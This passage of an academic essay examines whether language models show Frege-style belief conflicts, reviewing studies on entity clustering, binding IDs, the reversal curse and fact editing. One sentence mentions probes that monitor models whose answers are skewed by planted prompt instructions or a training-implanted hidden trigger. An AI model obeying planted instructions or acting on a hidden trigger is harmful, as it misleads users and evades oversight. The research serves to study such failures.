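These entries are close to Salmon's analysis, in which someone believes a proposition under a guise. They show that the judgments conflict and why the model might not have detected the conflict. A reader who disagrees with the last column, for example because the count of internal states used only questions about occupations, can still use the rest of the record.

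No existing method can produce such a log for a whole model, but Chalmers describes a step towards one, taken by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name goes with which country. Together the probes produce entries such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). If a text said where David Guetta lives and where Jack Back lives, a name probe that labels each name separately would list two people, even if the model had connected both names to the same man. The separate entries would result from how the researchers had labelled the data.

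A log of occurrent judgments could also miss the conflict. If one user asks only about David Guetta and another only about Jack Back, the log of each conversation may be consistent. The conflict appears only when someone compares the logs and knows that both names refer to the same man.

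## Whether activations represent one entity under several names

Researchers can test whether a real model represents one thing under several names by collecting its vectors at many occurrences of those names and checking whether the vectors for the same thing group together. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this for 7,877 entities (people, places, organisations and other things), calling each occurrence of a name a mention. Their study covers two difficulties: one name can belong to several entities, as "Georgia" belongs to a country and a US state, and one entity can have several names, as "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" name one man.

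### Grouping mentions by entity

The researchers used about 164,500 sentences from a dataset that records which entity each mention refers to. They took the vector at the last token of each mention, where earlier work had found that information about the entity collects. A language model processes text from left to right, so its vector for "Obama" in "Obama left office" can't reflect the words that follow. The researchers therefore gave the model every sentence twice in a row and took the vector from the second copy, where it could reflect the whole sentence.

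They then averaged the vectors for each entity to find its centre, and assigned every mention to the entity with the nearest centre. The mentions assigned to an entity form its cluster, which gets two scores:

- Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to the most common entity in it.
- Inverse purity is the share of the entity's own mentions that ended up in its cluster.

The final score combines them:

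F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose a dataset has ten mentions of the DJ Calvin Harris and ten of Guetta, eight as "David Guetta" and two as "Jack Back". The two "Jack Back" mentions fall nearest to Harris's centre, and the other eighteen mentions fall nearest to the centre of the person they refer to.

| Cluster | Contents | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
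| Guetta | 8 "David Guetta" | 8/8 = 1 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Harris | 10 "Calvin Harris", 2 "Jack Back" | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/10 = 1 | 0.91 |

Both entities score about 0.9, although the model has misplaced every mention of Jack Back. The scores are based on individual mentions, so a model can score well on an entity by correctly placing only its usual name. Measuring how well the model handles a rare name would require a separate score for that name.

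Sakata and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or earlier. They plotted F1 against the difficulty of the names and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 across difficulty levels. At their best layers, the models scored between 0.80 and 0.89 on names shared by several entities. On entities with several names, GPT-2 scored 0.66 and the other four a little over 0.8. FastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, scored 0.35 on shared names and 0.61 on entities with several names, only slightly below GPT-2.

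The measure of how much an entity's names vary is based on spelling. For two names, it is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "David Guetta" into "Jack Back" takes 10 edits and the longer name has 12 characters, so this pair would score 0.83. All the models did notably worse on entities that scored above 0.8. For example, Llama-2 7B had an F1 of only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés". The average scores are good largely because of easier cases such as "Emmy Awards" and "Emmys".

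The scores also depend on the layer. These are the figures for Llama-2 7B:

| Layer | One name, several entities | One entity, several names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0 the vectors contain nothing from the surrounding words, and the two Georgias are mixed together. By layer 8 the model has separated them and brought many coreferring names together. The Georgias stay separate through the last layer, but the coreferring names drift apart again, possibly because the later layers encode information for predicting the next word. So "the model represents both names as one entity" may describe layer 8 well but layer 32 poorly. This drift need not affect the model's answers, because attention at later words can pick up the information from layer 8 before it fades.

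### What else could bring the vectors together

Suppose one sentence describes David Guetta playing a house set in Ibiza, and another describes Jack Back doing the same. Because the model has already processed each sentence once, its vectors for both names can contain information about Ibiza and house music. The vectors could therefore be close together even if the name "Jack Back" never appeared in the model's training data. The comparison with FastText doesn't rule this out, since FastText ignores context.

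A better control would replace "Jack Back" with an invented name. If its vector fell just as close to Guetta's centre, the surrounding sentence would explain the closeness. Another control would put both real names in sentences that would fit anyone, such as "We met Jack Back yesterday". If the grouping depends on context, it still shows that models can work out whom a text is about. But a quiz question gives the model little except the name, so the grouping would do little to explain why the model answers "actor".

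The way the researchers shortened the vectors raises another problem. They had good reason to shorten them, because random vectors with as many entries as Llama-2 7B's scored 0.99, higher than the model itself. This happens because each vector helps to determine its own entity's centre. If an entity has n mentions with random vectors of d entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average squared distances are:

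- to the vector's own centre: d(1 − 1/n)
- to the centre of another entity with n mentions: d(1 + 1/n)

With five mentions, these are 0.8d and 1.2d. When d is in the thousands, chance variation is too small to close this gap, so almost every random vector lands in the right cluster even though the clusters are arbitrary. With 20 dimensions, random vectors scored 0.01, while Llama-2 7B still scored about 0.9. Sakata and colleagues therefore used 20 dimensions for their main comparisons.

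However, they got this result with linear discriminant analysis, which takes the correct entity labels and looks for the directions that best separate the labelled groups. If "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" have the same label, the method tends to pick directions along which their vectors are similar. A high score therefore shows that someone who already knows which names go together can find directions that group them, but the model may not use those directions. If they fitted and tested the directions on the same mentions, some of the score may also come from overfitting.

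The random vectors don't control for this, because the researchers generated them with 20 entries from the start. FastText's vectors went through the same procedure and scored 0.85 on the full dataset, against 0.91 for Llama-2 7B. So a fairly high overall score is possible without using context. To test a particular pair of names, one could fit the directions without any mentions of "Jack Back" and then see where those mentions fall.

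Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the representations were connected to what models say. They had Llama-2 7B complete sentences about organisations' founding dates and headquarters. The most common answer made up 71% of answers on average for 20 organisations with similar names, and 39% for 20 with very different names. The researchers take this as evidence that confused representations cause inconsistent answers, but unusual names may also be rarer and harder in other ways. Some inconsistent answers were close to each other. For example, the model gave 1847 as the founding year of "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

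In a more direct test, the researchers asked Llama-2 13B "Does X refer to A or B?", with options such as San Diego and San Francisco, and replaced X with the vector from a mention of one of them. With vectors from an early layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. It can therefore use these vectors to tell similar entities apart. But the correlation between an entity's F1 score and the model's accuracy on it was only 0.18, so how well an entity's mentions cluster is a weak predictor of how well the model identifies it.

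### Turning vectors back into names

If a vector represents a person and not just the letters of a name, it may be possible to turn it back into words. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the vector at the last token of a name and fed it back into the same model as if it were an input word. They trained one added vector to prompt the model to write out the name, and didn't change the model's weights. The best of the Pythia and Phi models they tested reproduced 65% of names exactly. Phi-2 reproduced 93% when it also had the original text to copy from.

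Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences without the text, so reproducing names takes more than a general ability to recall the last few words. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens. For rare names, the last vector often did not contain the whole name, so the vector at "Back" may hold little to begin with.

The scoring makes these results hard to apply to coreferring names. If the researchers took a vector from "NYC" and the model wrote "New York City", they counted this as a mistake. A model that merged "Jack Back" completely into "David Guetta" would therefore score worse, because it would lose track of which name it had read. Some of these mistakes would be the best evidence on our question. In one example, the model wrote "Paris" when given the vector for "City of Lights". If it wrote "David Guetta" when given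 the vector for "Jack Back" from a sentence with no other clues, it would have connected the two names by itself.

A single vector can also encode both a name and the entity it names. Some vectors may retain enough information about the name for the model to write it out, yet still be close to the vectors for other names of the same entity. Whether we say these names share a representational vehicle depends on which differences between their vectors we count.

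### Tags that connect facts within a text

A text can also introduce someone the model has never come across, and the model must then track which facts are about whom. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short texts in which, for instance, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The weights don't connect this Alice with France, so the connection must be in the activations.

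They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and that the tag doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair. It adds one tag to the vectors for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". If e is a person, a is a country and k is the number of the pair, the vectors are:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the part that represents the person or country, and b is the tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks up the country whose tag matches hers.

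Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B by estimating the average difference between the two tags and using it to swap them. The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by the original text:

| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

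Swapping either set of tags alone makes the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok. When both sets are swapped, they match again and the right answers return. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the tags. Feng and Steinhardt write that the model "believes" a text when its answers agree with it, but they say they mean this only as notation.

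*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that in nine models, tags based on the order of the pairs work well near the beginning and end of a text but become unreliable in the middle, where the models rely more on other mechanisms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) explains that one of these mechanisms uses the identity of the entity in the question.

Paperno compares binding IDs to the file cards of the linguist Irene Heim, who described understanding a text as keeping a card for each thing it mentions. The comparison works well in one respect, because matching tags, like a mental file, let the model combine two facts about Alice without the further premise that the Alice in the question is the one who lives in France.

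But a binding ID is only a label, with no information about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt took binding IDs from a task about coloured shapes and used them for people and countries, with an accuracy of 0.71 where chance was about a third. The IDs also last only as long as the text, unlike the files in Perry's theory. Even within a text, models may not keep an up-to-date file on each entity. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. Probes could not consistently read the current contents of all the boxes from the model's vector at the final token. The model may instead work out a box's contents when it needs them.

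A temporary file may also have to hold different facts about one thing. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three small models texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They found a part of the activations that controls which colour the model reports. When they trained this part on one kind of context, such as fiction, it also controlled the model's answers in others, such as a character's beliefs. So if two incompatible facts are attached to one entity in a model's activations, the model may simply be keeping track of two contexts.

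None of these experiments used two names for one thing. Suppose a text says that David Guetta lives in France and that Jack Back owns a boat. If the model tags each pair by the order in which it appears, it will give the two names different tags, even if its weights connect them. It would have two temporary representations of someone it usually treats as one man. To test this, we could ask the model where the owner of the boat lives and check whether changing Guetta's tag changes the answer.

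### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) show in *Slot Machines* that a fact can be present in a vector without being available for every question. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read the previous character's trait from the vectors at the next character's description. When they changed the information about Alice in the vectors at Bob's description, the model changed its answer about who came after her. But similar changes had virtually no effect on its answers about whether anyone in the list was tall or who the tall character was. For those questions, the model used the vectors at Alice's own description.

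This arrangement causes trouble with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where one word belongs to two facts. Several large open models often got questions about such sentences wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got them right, so mechanisms found in smaller models may not carry over to the strongest ones.

Conversely, a model can give a wrong answer while its activations contain the right information. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed the probes that produce entries such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The probes, which they trained on simple sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The entries still matched the text in three situations where models' answers don't: when the prompt contains planted instructions, when training has given the model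 a hidden trigger, and when the model has a gender bias. So a model could give a wrong answer about Jack Back even if its activations correctly represent what he does.

### A is left of B, and B is left of A

Some contradictions involve no change of name. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether one object was to the left or right of another. They then reversed the objects' roles in the question, which changes the correct answer because if A is left of B, then B is right of A. In another test, they swapped the objects' positions and kept the question the same, which should also change the answer.

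With photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 81.0% of the reversed pairs. If a is the accuracy on single questions and c is the share of pairs with two right answers, the share with exactly one right answer is:

2(a − c) = 2(0.889 − 0.810) ≈ 16%

Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that gets one question in a pair right and the other wrong has given the same answer to both. In about 16% of pairs, the model therefore placed A and B each to the left of the other, or each to the right. With text descriptions instead of photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy was 70.4% and its consistency 42.8%, which means it contradicted itself in about 55% of pairs. Accuracy alone can be misleading. On simple drawn scenes put into words, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or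 "above", and never got both questions in a pair right.

In these cases the model fails to reverse a relation that it can see or has just read, which is a different problem from failing to reverse a fact learned in training. These failures matter for Frege cases because they show how often a model contradicts itself when the names stay the same.

Song and colleagues looked inside three of the models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first looked for information about location in the vectors at the objects' names in the question. For each object, they subtracted the average vector for objects of that kind, such as red circles, and then averaged the differences across all objects in the same position. This gave one vector for each position, such as "left" or "right", which they call a location ID.

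They then changed the two objects' location IDs as if the objects had traded places, without changing the image or the question. At the most effective layers, this reversed 75%, 94% and 88% of the three models' answers about images, and 54%, 87% and 82% of their answers about text descriptions. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects, so the models use the location IDs when they answer.

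The location IDs aren't enough, because the answer also depends on which object the question asks about. Song and colleagues compared the vectors for the same object when it was the one to be located and when it was the point of reference. The differences pointed in a similar direction for many objects, even when the wording changed which object came first. Pushing the vectors the right way along this direction usually helped, and pushing them the wrong way made the correct answer less likely. The best result came from Pixtral reading descriptions of photographs, where accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.9% and consistency on reversed questions rose from 57.8% to 65.7%. The model still failed on about a third of the pairs, so a weak signal about roles is at most part of the problem.

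### Are these directions reference and sense?

Paperno interprets these results using Frege's distinction between sense and reference. The location ID behaves like a property of the referent, because it changes when the objects move but not when the question is reversed. The role direction behaves like a component of the sense, because it depends on how the question describes the scene and not on where the objects are. Since researchers can read and change the two separately, Paperno concludes that Frege's distinction can now be tested by experiment.

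The experiment separates two kinds of information, but the comparison with Frege is weaker. A location is not a referent, because a model that puts the red circle on the wrong side is still wrong about the red circle. Location can also be part of a sense, since "the object on the left" is one way of thinking of the circle. Paperno calls the location ID only a property of the referent, but in that case the experiment shows where the model places an object and doesn't explain what makes a vector stand for that object.

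The role direction is even less like the sense of a name. "Superman" has the same sense in "Superman saw Lex" and "Lex saw Superman", but its role differs, so the two sentences express different thoughts. Paperno can fairly call role a structural component of sense, but Frege's puzzle is about exchanging names for the same thing, which leaves the truth of an ordinary sentence unchanged, whereas swapping A and B in "A is left of B" makes a true sentence false.

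An experiment closer to Frege's puzzle would keep the object and its role the same and change only the description. Paperno suggests a similar experiment, in which changing a third object in the scene means a model has to write "the red circle" where "the circle" would have been enough. Researchers could then examine which layers select the object and which select the description.

Location IDs could also help test whether a model connects two names for one entity. Suppose a text says that David Guetta is standing to Anna's left and Calvin Harris to her right, and then asks whether Jack Back is to her left or right. The model could not have learned from its training where Back is standing. If the location ID for "left" appeared at "Jack Back", and changing it changed the answer, the model would have connected the two names. To check that it wasn't picking a DJ at random, we could ask the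 same question with an invented name.

### What this can show about the first two diagnoses

Activations can help decide between the first two diagnoses of the conflict over Guetta. The model may have two unconnected representations of him, or a single one that it fails to retrieve when asked about Jack Back. If "Jack Back" takes on Guetta's location in the invented scene, and its vector is near Guetta's in sentences that don't reveal his identity, then the names are connected. A wrong answer about Back's occupation would then look more like a retrieval failure.

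If neither happens, the names are probably unconnected in those settings. But this would not show that the model has two representations of Guetta, because it may have almost nothing stored under "Jack Back", in which case "actor" is a guess. To support the first diagnosis, we would also need to find information that the model reliably gives about Back but not about Guetta.

Even a perfect cluster would not show that the model believes the same things about Guetta and Back. The vectors could be close because both names belong to DJs. Similarly, Tesla's nearest neighbour in Sakata and colleagues' data was Nissan, another carmaker. Even if the vectors are close because both represent the same man, they don't represent a claim about him. Someone who thinks that Guetta is a DJ and someone who denies it can each have a single mental file on him. A cluster contains mentions from questions, denials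 and fiction as well as from statements, and a mention's cluster doesn't depend on whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

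## Why a stored fact can be reached from one question and not another

When a quiz question gives a model little more than a name, the model has to get the rest of the answer from its weights. A fact stored there can help with only some questions about a person, even if they all use the same name for him. So when a model gives a wrong answer about Jack Back, the cause may be the direction of the question rather than the unfamiliar name.

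### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, taught models facts about people who don't exist. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For 30 people the description always came before the name, and for another 30 the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training text also described a third group of people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The researchers then asked about the first 60 people in new wordings:

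| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When Berglund and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the model's answers, the right name was no more likely than a random one. This suggests that the model hadn't learned the reversed facts, rather than that it had learned them and didn't state them. Models could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in the prompt, so the failure wasn't simply due to bad logic.

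A likely explanation is that a sentence trains the model in only one direction. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" changes the weights so that the film becomes more probable after the name, but it doesn't require the model to predict the name from the film. Lv, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) using GLM, which can learn by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They trained two sizes of GLM on facts with the name first. The models answered none of the reverse questions correctly after next-token training, but answered 88% and 74% correctly after training on blanks.

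Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. Given a celebrity, it named the parent 79% of the time, but given the same parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which name came first when GPT-4's training text stated these facts. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, though Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

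Training on more text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words to make up most of a text while the rest are rare. Even the whole internet may mention an obscure fact in only one order.

### Newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguished between having a fact and being able to produce it. A model had "encoded" a fact if it could usually supply the fact after reading the Wikipedia text leading up to it. The researchers asked direct questions, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig, and reverse questions, such as which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

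GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Of those it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to 2.

This is much better than GPT-3's result, but it doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order, since many Wikipedia facts probably appear in both orders in their training text. Testing that requires teaching a model something new. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* with Gemma-3 4B, a small model from 2025. After ordinary next-token training, the model answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly.

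Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. If "Oasis" is an option, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, and do the same for the other bands. It could also do this when it reasons, by thinking of some bands and checking where each first played. The result shows that the fact is in the weights and that the model can use it to check an answer, but not that anything in the weights leads from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

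### How this differs from a Frege case

In both a Frege case and a reversal failure, a thinker has information about someone and can't use it when that person comes up in a different way. But Lois Lane's case depends on her having two ways of thinking of one man, usually under two names. GPT-4 failed with only one name for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who is the answer to one question and the subject of the other. It also had no false or conflicting view about her. Learning that Clark is Superman would help Lois, but no new information would help GPT-4 in the same way, because it needs only the fact it already stated.

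People have a milder form of this problem. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, but we don't conclude that someone who stumbles has no belief about which letter comes before Q. A model's failure on a reverse question is similarly poor evidence that it lacks the belief.

The reversal curse affects how we should test for Frege cases. "Jack Back is David Guetta" and "David Guetta is Jack Back" state the same identity, but a model trained only on the first may recall Guetta when given Back's name and fail to recall Back when given Guetta's. It could then use Guetta's birthplace to answer a question about Back, yet leave out Back's tracks when asked to list Guetta's. This would look like a failure to merge two mental files, when the model had only learned the identity in one direction. To avoid this, the training text should state the identity in both orders.

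### Reversal with and without names

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that transformers can learn to reverse facts when each entity has its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. They invented entities and six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of". For some entities, the training data gave every fact in both directions, so that a model could learn the rule. For others, it gave only one direction, and they tested the model on the other.

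The models' scores are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right answer in the model's ranking of candidates. A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.975, and generally did better when they had more entities to learn from.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. The accuracy of ordinary transformers on reversed facts fell to 0.0%. The facts and the rule had not changed, so the names must have caused the failure. Wang and Sun suggest two reasons, which they call inconsistency and entanglement.

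Inconsistency means that the model represents one entity differently in different roles. When it reads "Mary Stone's husband is", its lower layers combine the two tokens of her name into a vector for her. When it completes "Tom Smith's wife is", its upper layers produce a vector that predicts her name. Ordinary training doesn't require these vectors to match, so what the model learned about her when her name was the answer may not be available when she is the subject. This is a little like Peter's case, since he has two ways of thinking of Paderewski under one name. But Peter thinks he has heard of two men, and nothing here suggests that the model represents Mary Stone as two women.

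### How learning about one name changes another

Entanglement means that learning about one entity alters the vector for another. Suppose a layer produces a vector a for one entity and b for another by adding up the same set of columns, v₁, v₂ and so on, in different amounts:

a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

The columns are part of the weights. The amounts α and β depend on the names in the text and on the layers below. Let L be the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Training can't change a directly. It can only change the columns, and by the chain rule of calculus, each column affects the loss through both entities:

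∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b

A training step of size η moves each column by −η ∂L/∂vᵢ. If α stays fixed, we can add up the effects on a:

Δa = −η Σ αᵢ(αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b) = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the loss for a. The second moves a in the direction that reduces the loss for b, by an amount that depends on how much α and β overlap.

For example, let α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), so that both entities use the middle column. Then ‖α‖² = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and αᵀβ = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which gives:

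Δa = −2η ∂L/∂a − η ∂L/∂b

Suppose η is 0.1, the loss for a falls fastest when a moves in the direction (1, 0), and the loss for b falls fastest when b moves in the direction (0, 1). Then a moves by 0.1 × [2(1, 0) + (0, 1)], or (0.2, 0.1). The second entry of this change comes entirely from the loss for b. If the training text had been only about b, a would still have moved by (0, 0.1). If the term from b had been (−2, 0), it would have cancelled the term from a, and a would not have moved.

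This derivation covers only one layer and omits some details of a real transformer, but it helps with the question of different names for the same person. The overlap αᵀβ depends partly on how the names are spelled, and it depends on whom they refer to only if the lower layers have already learned to connect them. Facts about two unrelated people called Jack may therefore interfere with each other, while "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" may have almost no overlap, so that learning something under one name leaves the vector for the other unchanged. This could be one reason why Nishida and colleagues found that models answer most consistently when two names differ only in spelling. If so, some of that consistency comes from the shared letters and not from recognizing that the names belong to one person.

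### A redesigned model

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun designed a model in which one group of layers turns a name into a vector for an entity, and a second group predicts the vector of the answer instead of its tokens. Training pulls the prediction towards the vector that the first group produces for the right entity and away from those for other entities. The vector predicted when Mary Stone is the answer therefore has to match the one produced when she is the subject.

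With one layer in each group, this model scored 0.864 on reversed facts. With three layers in the first group and 18 in the second, it scored only 0.230. Wang and Sun had predicted such a decline, because the effects of entanglement accumulate from layer to layer. Scores also fell when more entities shared each token. Replacing part of the first group with a memory layer, which in effect gives every name its own slot, raised the scores considerably. But adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer didn't help, so separate slots were useful only once the model had consistent vectors.

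Wang and Sun say that their solution relies on knowing in advance where in the network an entity's vector will be. The memory layer also assumes that each entity has exactly one name, and they note that synonyms would impede learning. That assumption is false in a Frege case, where one entity has two names. A model with separate slots for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" would be less likely to confuse Guetta with other people, but also less likely to learn that Back is the same man.

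A model can also learn to answer reverse questions without storing each fact as one piece. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words. This raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from near zero to 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, and to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy stayed at 0% if they never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. They then compared the vectors the models used to predict each answer. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe often couldn't tell whether two vectors came from the same fact or different facts.

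Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is suggestive, but the models were about to produce different words in the two cases, so we would expect the vectors to differ at that point even if an earlier step had used a single record. The probe could also have missed a non-linear connection. If this interpretation is right, the improved models behave as if they had one belief but store it as two entries.

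### Tracing and editing the Eiffel Tower

So far, the evidence about storage has come from training. A method called causal tracing looks for the point at which a model retrieves a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it, and it works in three runs. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they would be:

1. Run the model normally and save all its activations.
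2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it can no longer tell what the sentence is about and "Paris" becomes less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation vector to its value from the normal run, and see how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.6 after restoring one vector, that vector has an indirect effect of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Meng and colleagues measured this effect for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs, the small networks inside the layers.

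This suggests that GPT-2 XL's middle layers have begun to retrieve facts about the tower by the time the model has processed "Tower", before it processes the rest of the question. A question that never mentions the tower would not start this process. Tracing shows only that restoring this vector is enough to bring back part of the answer, not that the fact is stored in layer 15.

To test whether the MLPs store facts, Meng and colleagues tried to change one. They treated a weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that receives a key, k, and returns a value, Wk. Let k* be the key for "Eiffel Tower" and v* a value that makes the model answer "Rome". Their edit replaces W with:

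Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C describes the keys that ordinary text produces and helps to limit damage to other facts. The new matrix returns exactly v* for the key k*. Across 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Its answers about similar subjects, which should not have changed, mostly stayed the same.

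### What an edit leaves unchanged

Paraphrases of this kind still name the subject. In Chalmers's example, an edited model didn't place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt began with Rome. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, found similar failures in further tests, mostly on GPT-2. The edited model talked about the Colosseum when prompts started from Rome, and it still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when they started from Paris. Meng and colleagues also say that their edits work in one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits.

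The Paris result is more telling, because nobody who had fully taken in the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome would still place it in Paris. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could still mention the Colosseum first, since Rome has many sights.

The edit changed one association and left the rest alone, so the editor is partly responsible for the model's apparently contradictory beliefs about where the tower is. The conflict is more informative about the model before the edit. We would have said then simply that it believed the Eiffel Tower was in Paris, since it answered correctly whichever way we asked. But the edit changed one answer and not the other, which shows that they depended on at least partly separate states. So when we attribute a single belief to a model, we may be describing several associations that happen to agree.

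Thibodeau also tested different words for the edited subject. After an edit to where "cheese" comes from, answers for the French word "fromage" stayed the same, but answers for words such as "cheddar" sometimes changed. An edit about Jeff Bezos only sometimes changed answers about the "founder of Amazon". These results come from a handful of prompts on old models, and GPT-2 may not have connected "fromage" with cheese even before the edit.

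The formula for the edit predicts how far it should carry over. If another name produces the key k′, then the value that the memory returns for it changes by:

Ŵk′ − Wk′ = [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*] (v* − Wk*)

The fraction in square brackets is 1 for the name in the edit and 0 for a name whose key, by this measure, doesn't overlap with the edited name's key. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 1, 0) and k′ = (0, 1, 1), the fraction is 1/2, so the second name gets half of the change. As in Wang and Sun's equation, the transfer depends on how much the two names overlap inside the network, not on whether they refer to the same thing.

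This means we might be able to test for a Frege case by editing. We could edit a model so that it gives David Guetta a false birthplace, and then ask where Jack Back was born. If the false birthplace carries over to Back but not to other DJs or to invented names, the model must have connected the two names before the edited layer. If it doesn't carry over, the names may be unconnected, or the model may connect them only in a later layer. We would first have to check that the model gave Guetta's real birthplace for both names. Otherwise, if the false birthplace didn't carry over, we couldn't tell whether the edit had missed a shared fact or there was no shared fact.

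More recent work suggests that an edit changes more inside a model than one word. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares which internal features are active before and after an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Features related to Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features related to French history disappeared. So the edited model links the tower to much of what it associates with Rome. That makes the new state somewhat more like a belief, but it would not affect the answer to a prompt that fails to activate the edited association.

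### Learning an identity and a fact separately

An edit changes a fact that the model already had. We can also teach a model a fact under one description, teach it separately that the description and a name pick out the same person, and see whether it can state the fact using the name. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, ran an experiment that amounts to this, although they designed it to study reversal. They trained a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions and answers about 100 invented couples:

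- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

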